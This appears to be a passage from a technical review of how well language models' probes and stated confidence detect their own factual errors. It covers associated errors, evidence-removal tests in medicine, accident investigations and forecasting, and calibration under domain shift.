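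The larger gap in the premise is that the network can produce two answers through the same pathway while passing different information along it. When LLaMA answers a question about Obama, information flows from his name to the last position whether the answer is right or wrong. But if the model has also stored the right answer, that answer may still be represented, more weakly, when the model gives the wrong one, and a probe could in principle detect that the two are competing.

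There is some evidence that the right answer is often within reach. In a newer part of their work on 16 open models, Ruscio and Thompson gave models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. For answers of more than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English question sets, while random, wrong or generic openings didn't help. (The first token also gives information away. A model that sees "Hon" after a question about a city has a much easier question.)

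Larger models show a similar pattern on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, where one fact rules out one of two similar people. With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about both deciding facts in about 61% of the cases it got wrong. Knowing neither fact accounted for at most 5.5% of any model's errors.

Neither study sorted errors by how much they depended on the subject, so they don't establish that the right answer is present in associated errors specifically. Still, their results make it risky to conclude that a probe would find nothing just because the route is shared.

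### Do probes detect only recall?

Cheang and colleagues used simple probes in fairly restrictive positions. Their probe at the last position used only the network's final layer, apparently at the end of the prompt, before the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B stored an assessment of its answer just after writing it. A probe that reads only the prompt would miss any such assessment.

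Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested what probes on the answer itself depend on, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. For each answer, they blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the answer question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't. Removing the question altogether gave the same division, as the probe's predictions stayed almost the same for answer-anchored cases.

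Probes use information beyond what flows from the subject. However, question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects and had higher accuracy than answer-anchored cases. Associated errors also concentrate on popular subjects, so they may fall mostly among the question-anchored cases, where the probe depends on the route that right and wrong answers share.

Luo and colleagues used the model's activations to predict which group an answer belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 for the three models they report in detail. Using this prediction to adjust the model's attention during detection raised the detection AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.776 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA. They didn't report results for associated errors, so the improvement could have come entirely from easier cases.

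Errors that a model repeats every time are a closer substitute for associated errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. They tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, using science questions and TriviaQA. The ranges in the table cover all four models and both question sets.

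| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The probes read the activations at the end of the answer, from whichever layer worked best on held-out data. They still did worse on self-consistent errors, but much better than Cheang and colleagues' probes did on associated errors. The two categories differ because a model can repeat a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with the subject. The questions also covered many topics, so some of the success may come from information about the question. Cheang and colleagues asked only four kinds of question, all about people, so their probes had fewer shortcuts.

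When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B, which had only read the question and Qwen's answer, reached 0.813, and one on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. Llama's activations contain no record of how Qwen arrived at its answer. This suggests that most of what the probe on Qwen detected was available to any model that could read the answer and judge whether it fitted the question.

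This is evidence against the premise that probes detect only whether recall took place, but it gives little reason to think that a model can monitor its own recall. A second model helps mainly because it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. An association common enough to mislead both models would presumably mislead the second probe too.

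Better training examples may also help, though the gains so far are modest. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could answer consistently but got wrong when the prompt changed. They report that in 9% to 43% of cases the model gave the wrong answer with high certainty. Probes trained on these confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods at reducing them. These errors resemble associated ones because the model has relevant knowledge and is confident, but the researchers didn't check whether an association with the subject caused them.

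Gekhman and colleagues' work on hidden knowledge is harder to reconcile with the sceptical argument, because their probe sometimes scored a right answer that the model never produced higher than the wrong answers it kept producing. But the probe had an easier task than an ordinary detector, because the researchers included the right answer among the candidates.

### Associations with a name and associations with a person

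The results of Saynova et al. and Cheang et al. conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of association. Saynova et al. studied links between a category of names and an answer, such as Japanese-sounding names and Japan, which a model can use without having learned anything about the particular person. Cheang et al. studied links between one person and an answer, such as Obama and Chicago, which a model can only have learned from text about that person.

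Cheang and colleagues call an error "unassociated" when it depends little on the subject, but such an error can still come from summary knowledge about names or about the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to an invented name hardly changed the heuristic predictions. If the same thing happened with a real but obscure person, and the prediction was wrong, their rule would probably class the error as unassociated, even though it came from a learned association with the surname.

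Cheang and colleagues also left out relations such as citizenship, because models can often guess the answer from surface patterns. Their data therefore contain few examples of the heuristics that Saynova and colleagues studied. Both sets of results fit a simple account in which activity in the middle layers at the subject reflects how much the model has retrieved about that subject. Activity would be low when the model based its answer on a surname and higher when it had retrieved information about the person, whether or not the answer was right.

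Even surname heuristics aren't always easy to detect, as the failure of probes in Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented people showed.

Neither study covers a well-known person whose name suggests the wrong country. The model's stored fact about that person would conflict with its heuristic about the name. Saynova and colleagues excluded predictions that matched a surface cue from their examples of exact recall, and Cheang and colleagues excluded the relevant questions. We therefore don't know what the network's internal state looks like when the model follows a heuristic instead of a stored fact.

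### From average differences to single answers

Most of the internal evidence consists of averages over hundreds of examples, and a difference in averages can be real but of little use for judging a single answer. Suppose an internal measurement is normally distributed with the same spread for recalled facts and associations, and the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 examples of each, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, leaving little doubt that it exists, but the AUROC would be only about 0.56.

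*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) reports that one type of hallucination in GPT-2-small, a very small model from 2019, had a stable average signal in 19 of 20 runs. But a classifier that tried to assign individual cases to their types got only 18.5% of each type right on average.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. When Saynova and colleagues combined exact recall, heuristic recall and guesses in roughly equal numbers, the average causal tracing result looked like exact recall, even though about two-thirds of the examples were heuristic recall or guesses. An average for "associated errors" could likewise hide a group that looks quite different from correct answers.

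Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the causal tracing results for each individual prediction to identify its scenario. The network was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly labelled 218 of 250 cases of exact recall and labelled 17 as heuristics. Of 250 heuristic cases, it correctly labelled 165 and labelled 23 as exact recall.

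This is the best evidence that the source of a single prediction can be identified. But the classifier has the same confound as the averages, since it could do well by separating real subjects from invented ones. Its examples also included no confident errors about well-known people, because the examples of exact recall were all correct. And causal tracing requires many runs of the model for each answer, so it is much less practical than an ordinary probe.

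### Newer methods and what they have been tested on

Several studies from 2026 report better detection methods, and some describe errors that sound like associated ones. None of the studies below tested the distinction Cheang and colleagues drew.

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B to find features that pushed the model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one, then trained a probe on the 100 strongest. The probe's AUROC was 0.929 on new questions from the collection it was trained on and 0.804 on TriviaQA, where it was only 1.5 points better than an existing detector that used ordinary activations. One feature was most active when the model confused people in the same field, such as Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. This looks very much like an error from association, but the evidence is a few of the clearest examples, and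 the study gives no separate AUROC for such errors. Many of the errors the probe caught could be ones that don't come from association and are easier to detect.

*D-Score* (2026) covers unsupported claims that the model itself represents as unlikely to be true, so its method leaves out many associated errors by definition. If an association is strong enough to make the model represent "Chicago" as true, the score is not meant to detect the error.

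Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found sparse features for uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. They used short logic stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes, where the clues either settle its location or leave two options open. Certainty appeared to be the model's default, and a small group of uncertainty features could override it. Strengthening the top 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly stated the location as certain, but brought only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings below the maximum. All the information in these stories is in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether the features become active when the model has recalled the wrong fact.

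Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted confident errors by whether the model could be made to answer correctly. They varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding information. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed uncertainty. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. When they retested 14 existing methods on two models, signals from inside the network were more informative about confabulations than signals from the output were.

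That result is encouraging for probes, but its categories do not match those of Cheang and colleagues. "Chicago" would be a semantic illusion if some wording of the question led the model to answer "Honolulu", and a confabulation if no wording did. A confident guess about an obscure person could also be a confabulation. The advantage of internal signals might therefore come from detecting that a question is about an obscure person, which Cheang and colleagues found probes already do well.

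One kind of network, the hybrid language model, keeps exact memory and association in different places. It combines attention, which can look back at individual words, with a recurrent state, a running summary of the text. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested two such models on a list of words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been in the list. The models correctly answered no using only attention, but often answered yes using only the recurrent state, though they rarely did so for unrelated words. A disagreement between the two could be a sign that an answer rests on association. But the experiment tested memory for words in the prompt, and a model has no comparable list to look back at for facts stored in training.

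A direct test for stored facts would keep the person and the answer the same and change only the question. Cheang and colleagues give the example that Obama studied in Chicago but wasn't born there. A probe that detects only a strong link between Obama and Chicago should give both answers the same score, while one that detects whether the model retrieved the right fact should score the first higher. The test would need many such pairs, with each relation correct in half of them. Otherwise the probe could succeed by learning that models are usually right about where people studied and wrong about where they were born.

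## Confidence when the facts that decide the case are missing

Researchers can delete a fact from a prompt and measure how the model's confidence changes, which is easier than removing a fact the model has stored, such as Obama's birthplace. The confidence should fall if it depended on the deleted fact and hardly change if it depended on summary knowledge.

### A fair removal test

Suppose a patient's file has ten findings, and one of them, a blood test, settles whether she has had a heart attack. A fair test compares two shortened versions of the file. One leaves out the blood test, and the other leaves out a finding of similar length that has no bearing on the diagnosis, such as an old ankle injury. The effect of the deciding fact is

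$$\text{effect} = \text{confidence}_{\text{no blood test}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{no ankle injury}}$$

If a model is 60% confident without the blood test and 94% confident without the ankle injury, the effect is −34 points. If the figures are 88% and 89%, the effect is −1 point, and the model was barely using the blood test. Comparing the file without the blood test to the full file isn't enough, because a model might also become less confident whenever a file is shorter or looks incomplete.

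If 60% of patients with the other nine findings have had a heart attack, the model's confidence should fall to 60%, not 50%. Researchers therefore need to measure the model's accuracy on each version, and confidence should fall about as far as accuracy does. The test also fails if the remaining findings settle the diagnosis, if the file states that something is missing, or if the model memorized the case during training. None of the studies below both measures stated confidence and rules out all of these problems.

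### Medical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. One experiment added warnings to the prompt, the strongest being that the information might not be enough to diagnose with certainty. Another replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

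| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
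| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

The strongest warning lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points. Models were right to ignore it, because the questions still contained all their original information and accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The researchers nevertheless treat the small drop in confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Four of the five models were overconfident to begin with, but this experiment can't show whether their confidence depended on the facts of the case.

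Removing the right option doesn't remove any case facts either. A model that has worked out the right answer can detect that it isn't listed. "Insufficient information" is then not strictly true, because the question still contains enough information, so the low rates of choosing that option are hard to interpret.

The confidence figures are more useful, because a model that knew the right answer should have little confidence in the wrong ones. GPT-4o picked a wrong option with more than 80% confidence on 42.8% of the questions, about two-thirds of all its wrong picks. GPT-5 did so on 18.6%, less than a quarter of its wrong picks. GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" less often than GPT-4o, but its stated confidence fell much further, so the two measures rank the models differently.

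Llama's confidence rose when the right option was missing, but its token probabilities for the option it chose averaged only 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split over four options. The study doesn't give token probabilities for the original questions, so we can't tell whether they fell.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) varied the case facts themselves. It described 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's-type disease or depression. The evidence for one diagnosis over the other ranged from strong to evenly balanced, and was clear, conflicting or incomplete. An incomplete description might leave out memory tests or a relative's account. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, diagnosed each patient under three versions of the prompt and gave its confidence.

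After adjusting for the strength of the evidence, Nazzal found that missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect (a fall of 0.1 points). The adjustment probably masks part of the response to conflict, because a finding that points to the other diagnosis also weakens the overall evidence, and some of its effect is therefore attributed to evidence strength. The unadjusted averages, excluding the evenly balanced cases, differ somewhat from these results.

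| Information | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 83.9% | 100% |
| Conflicting | 78.1% | 86.1% |
| Missing | 73.2% | 94.4% |

The model's confidence fell about twice as far as its accuracy when information was missing, but less than half as far when information conflicted. All the errors on conflicting descriptions involved patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's mixed with signs of depression. On these patients, the model was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. This result is tentative and needs follow-up because it comes from nine answers about three invented patients.

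The missing-information result is the best evidence in medicine that a model's stated confidence responds to missing case facts. However, Nazzal didn't test the effect of removing an irrelevant detail, so we don't know how much of the fall in confidence came from the description simply being less detailed. The building blocks for the descriptions also included cues for missing information, so some descriptions may have included an explicit statement that something was missing. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed every patient whose case had a right answer, with an average confidence of 78.6%, so testing a stronger model would require harder cases.

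### Investigations that should stay open

Official accident reports often conclude that nobody could determine the cause, so they are a good source of cases that lack the deciding evidence. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, built 731 cases from reports on aviation, rail, shipping, chemical plants and vehicle defects, and from faults in computer servers. A model starts with a few items of evidence and the titles of the rest. It can request more over up to 15 turns, and then it either closes the case by naming a cause or leaves it open and states what is missing.

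In one case, a small plane failed to climb after take-off and hit trees. An engine test gave a low reading for one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, took the low reading as proof of engine failure and treated the case as settled. Gemini 3.8 Flash also treated the case as settled, even though it wrote that the reason for the low reading could not be determined.

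Their removal test is the closest to the ideal one. They started from the evidence that GPT-6 Sol, the model that produced their training examples, had cited when it closed a case. They deleted all of that evidence from one version of the file and the same number of other items from a control version. Deleted items simply don't appear in the list of titles, so the file doesn't announce the gap. The table shows how often each model closed the 23 accident and defect cases. (The other 39 cases in the full test came from servers.)

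| Model | Full file | Other items removed | Deciding items removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.0% | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 50.7% | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.0% | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 |

The base model and Gemini closed nearly as many cases without the deciding evidence as with it. The remaining evidence may still have been enough to justify closing them. To reduce that possibility, Bi and colleagues separately examined 20 cases, including some from servers, where nothing left in the file seemed to restate the deleted items. In these cases, the effect was −23.3 points for the fine-tuned model and −8.3 for the base model, while Gemini closed slightly more cases without the deciding evidence than without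 the other items.

With only 23 cases, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model could be due to chance. The difference is clearer over all 62 cases (−16.7 against −1.6), but the server cases have no official report, and GPT-6 Sol decided which of them should close.

Bi and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily better at judging when to close a case. GPT-6 Sol had no special training for this task, yet it responded to the missing evidence more than any other model, which is some evidence against a strong version of that claim. But the comparison favours GPT-6 Sol, because the deleted items were the ones it had itself relied on.

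The fine-tuning used 545 example investigations, which GPT-6 Sol wrote with access to the official analysis. The examples had to include cases left open, because a model trained without them closed or failed to finish every case, even those with no official cause. The examples also contained a running list of hypotheses, with notes on how each new item of evidence strengthened or weakened them. Without that list, removing the deciding evidence had a smaller effect (−8.7 points instead of −26.1), although the model's decisions were no less accurate. The fine-tuned model was also overcautious, closing only 45% of the test cases it should have closed.

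Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the right decision, repaired most of that. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cases that should close and cases that should stay open, rose from 69.2% to 83.3%. But a rule that uses only a case's source scores 83.0%, because most aviation and vehicle cases stay open and most others close. The model had learned more than this rule, since its accuracy within each source also rose, from 60.4% to 74.1%. But its dependence on the deciding evidence fell to −15.9 points, and to −5.0 on the 20 stricter cases. The reward seems to have taught the model partly to judge what kind of case it had, which is summary knowledge.

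These figures all measure decisions, not stated probabilities. The two can differ, as in the plane crash case, where Gemini acknowledged the gap in its text but ignored it in its decision. The judges also disagreed a lot about the text itself. GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 55% did. Both found far fewer of these overstatements in the fine-tuned model's answers (35% and 11%).

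### When a name takes the place of the evidence

Removing evidence may have no effect because the model can answer from a name. *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 on 286 gene-disease pairs. For each pair, companies had completed a mid-stage (Phase II) trial of a drug that targets the gene, and the model had to predict whether the work had gone further. The prompt named the gene and the disease and included a dossier of mostly genetic evidence. The researchers varied the names and the dossier separately.

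| Prompt | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names without the dossier | 83.6% | 72.2% |
| Names and dossier | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Dossier with codes instead of names | 53.1% | 63.9% |
| False names | 20.2% | 71.1% |

Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 52.1% of the time, so the dossier alone gave the model almost no help in predicting the outcome. Across the ten conditions, accuracy varied by 63 points, but average confidence varied by only 12.

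With the real names, the model was probably using memorised outcomes. When Brilli and Georgila withheld the dossier and asked for the recorded outcome instead of a prediction, the model gave an answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. Those answers matched its predictions 93.7% of the time. Its estimates of how many drug programmes a commercial database listed for each pair also correlated with the actual counts (a rank correlation of 0.65), which nobody could work out from biology. This would be situational knowledge stored in the model instead of drawn from the dossier.

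The false-name condition is more worrying. Accuracy was 20%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model answered about the case the names pointed to and that this case often had the opposite outcome. Its 71% confidence might even have been reasonable for the named case, but it didn't reflect any conflict between the names and the dossier. When codes replaced the names, confidence fell by about 9 points and accuracy by 25.

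The dossier was weak evidence. A simple statistical model trained on its genetic fields did no better than chance on these pairs, which is one reason deleting the dossier tells us little. Accuracy rose by 5 points when the dossier was deleted, but it was also higher with no dossier than with a scrambled one or one from another case, so the model may simply have done better with a shorter prompt. To check that their method could detect useful evidence, the researchers added a line that gave the right outcome 95% of the time, and the model's accuracy rose to 96.2%.

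Brilli and Georgila's cleaner test used 96 multiple-choice questions about biology papers, each with the passage that contains the answer. They blanked out more and more of each passage but kept the names, then repeated the test with codes in place of the names.

| Words removed from the passage | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
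| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% |

With the full passage, the names made no difference. As more of the passage was removed, the model's accuracy depended more on them. This is sensible, since anyone would fall back on general or remembered knowledge when the text is missing. A user would want the model's confidence to fall from near certainty to about 50% as the passage is removed, but the study reports confidence only for the drug predictions.

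### Forecasting from the question alone

In forecasting, the deciding fact doesn't exist yet, and a model without access to news also lacks most of the facts that would help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five such models on 300 yes-or-no questions from KalshiBench, a set of questions taken from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All 300 resolved after October 1, 2025, by which time the models' training data had ended. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

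| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

All five models were overconfident, but the study's calibration scores probably overstate by how much. Nel asked the models for the probability of "yes", but some seem to have given their confidence in the answer they chose. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet only one of the probabilities it gave was below 50%. Its ECE of 0.395 therefore seems to have been calculated as if a confident "no" were a confident "yes". Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse depends largely on that figure. The table appears to use confidence in the chosen answer, and on that measure GPT-5.2 was about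 15 points too confident and Claude about 5.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, ran a larger test with 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. About half concerned events from the end of June 2025 onwards. For these, always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate, with 0.234. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones. (The test may flatter Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran to January 2026 and so could have covered some of the events.)

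The decomposition for Claude Opus shows where its small advantage came from. Its reliability term was 0.012, so it was fairly well calibrated, but its resolution was only 0.034 out of an uncertainty of 0.215. It mostly gave sensible base rates and only slightly separated likely events from unlikely ones. The Claude models' errors were also more correlated on these events than on events from before 2025 (0.75 against 0.53 on average), which Li and colleagues attribute to a shared tendency to hedge towards the base rate.

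### Forecasting with access to news

These results come from models that were given only the question, and they badly understate what AI forecasters can do with search. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

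Part of this success comes from summary knowledge. ForecastBench combines questions about regular data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data series first, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they are especially well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates. Cassi's system has since ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, is sceptical of the market scores because forecasters receive the current market price with the question. As of August, no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten that price. A good score could therefore partly reflect what traders knew about the case.

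In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander considers it an open problem how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. None of these comparisons of AI with people tests whether a system becomes less confident when its search finds nothing useful.

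More information doesn't always help. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 forecasting questions, first without news excerpts and then with up to ten from before each question's date. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
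| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each category has only 25 questions, so some of these differences could be chance. The study also reports calibration, but its confidence figures seem to mix the same two scales as KalshiBench's. Two individual errors are more instructive, because in both the added news matched the question's words or topic but didn't settle the answer. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and answered "yes". The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to "no". In the other case, headlines that tariffs on China were likely to rise led a model to forecast, wrongly, that they would pass 150%.

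Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model that reads news articles before it answers. It was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. Its stated confidence was too high in the upper range. Forecasts made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence came true 44% of the time.

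A probe on its activations was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. But the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. In two larger GLM models, probes did have a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.77 against 0.67 and 0.78 against 0.69), although for one of them the advantage was uncertain without the cases where the reasoning gave the answer away.

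Removing one article at a time moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt, so a user who read it would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

Some of the 107 cases may be false alarms. Each probability was an average of just three runs, so a shift of 5 points could arise by chance, and the reasoning would then have nothing to reflect. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases, which suggests a real change inside the model. However, the probe's readings came from the same runs as the forecasts, so a chance shift could have moved both.

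The model's confidence may also have little to do with its reasoning. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, its stated confidence on each question was nearly the same as after full reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and its accuracy was only 1.9 points lower. Most of its confidence seems to come from its first reading of the prompt.

The model's forecasts depend on what the articles contain, though not necessarily on how good they are. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted one fabricated article into the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model adopted its misleading evidence on 84% of 489 questions, nearly always citing it openly. A removal test alone would classify this model as relying on evidence, because its forecasts change when articles are removed. Testing whether it relies on the facts that decide the case also requires replacing good evidence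 with bad.

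## How calibration fails when the domain changes

Confidence that matches accuracy on one kind of question can be far off on another. Domain shift occurs when a confidence score is used on questions that differ from those used to fit or test it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image, text and advertising classifiers on data increasingly unlike their training data. Calibration worsened as the difference grew, and rescaling the scores beforehand on data like the training data did little to prevent this.

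Confidence based on summary knowledge is especially likely to become miscalibrated when the domain changes. In the surname example, 90% confidence was well calibrated until most of the questions concerned exceptions.

### A shifted scale and a lost ranking

Suppose a model answers 200 exam questions. It gives 80% confidence to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 40% to the other 100, of which 40 are right. It then answers 200 specialist questions. Again it gives 80% to half of its answers and 40% to the rest, but now only 60 of the 200 are right. The table shows two ways those 60 could be distributed between the two confidence levels.

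| Case | Right at 80% | Right at 40% | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Specialist questions, shifted scale | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Specialist questions, lost ranking | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

When the scale shifts, the model's confidence scores are too high, but answers with higher scores are still more likely to be correct. A researcher with some labelled specialist answers can correct 80% to 50% and 40% to 10%, which brings the ECE back to 0. If a user then accepts only the higher-scored answers, 50% of them are correct, compared with 30% if the user accepts every answer.

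If the ranking is lost, relabelling changes both scores to 30%. The ECE is again 0, but the user can no longer use the scores to pick out the better answers. Before relabelling, the two specialist cases have the same accuracy and ECE, so a researcher needs AUROC or another measure of ranking to tell them apart.

When Yang and colleagues corrected Qwen3-8B's stated confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.276 to 0.028, but the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy stayed at 0.32. On the harder SimpleQA Verified, the ECE fell by more, from 0.549 to 0.021, but confidence remained almost unrelated to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.02 before the correction and 0.04 after.

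Qwen got only 3% of the SimpleQA questions right, so there was little to rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got only 4% right and its stated confidence still had a rank correlation of 0.33.

### Deciding when to look something up

Many systems use retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Searching takes time and can turn up misleading text, so some systems retrieve only when the model's confidence is low. This works only if the model is less confident on the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

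*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen2.5-32B first answered without documents. If the probabilities of its top two options differed by less than a threshold, the system added five documents and the model answered again. The table compares never retrieving with always retrieving, and gives the AUROC of the probability gap.

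| Questions | Accuracy, no retrieval | Accuracy, always retrieving | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence ranked answers well where retrieval made little difference, but failed to rank them where retrieval helped most. On the specialist questions, the best threshold sent every question to retrieval. Sample agreement and stated confidence ranked answers little or no better than the probability gap did.

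She and colleagues also tried five ways of correcting the scores, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507. One of the five gave more weight to questions that resembled the licensing exam. It distinguished specialist questions from exam questions, but did not predict which specialist questions the model would get right.

The exact figure is uncertain. On a sample of 200 specialist questions, the same probability gap had an AUROC of 0.391, and a third comparison in the paper gives 0.45. Taken literally, these figures would mean that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. But the sample contained only about 30 right answers, so chance could account for much of the variation.

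A more basic difficulty is that Qwen may have picked almost all its answers at random. The specialist questions have ten options, so random picks would be right 10% of the time. A model that could answer about 5% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 14.8%. Nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky, and no confidence score could identify those. Even a score that perfectly separated the questions the model could answer from its random picks would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

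Guessing is a much weaker explanation for the results of the five larger models, which got 31% to 58% of the specialist questions right. The AUROC of their stated confidence on these questions was between 0.41 and 0.61. For three of them, it had been much higher on the licensing exam (0.82 to 0.87). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had been close to chance on the exam too, so the change of domain can't explain their poor results. All five exam figures are imprecise, because each model got only 8 to 26 of the 200 exam questions wrong.

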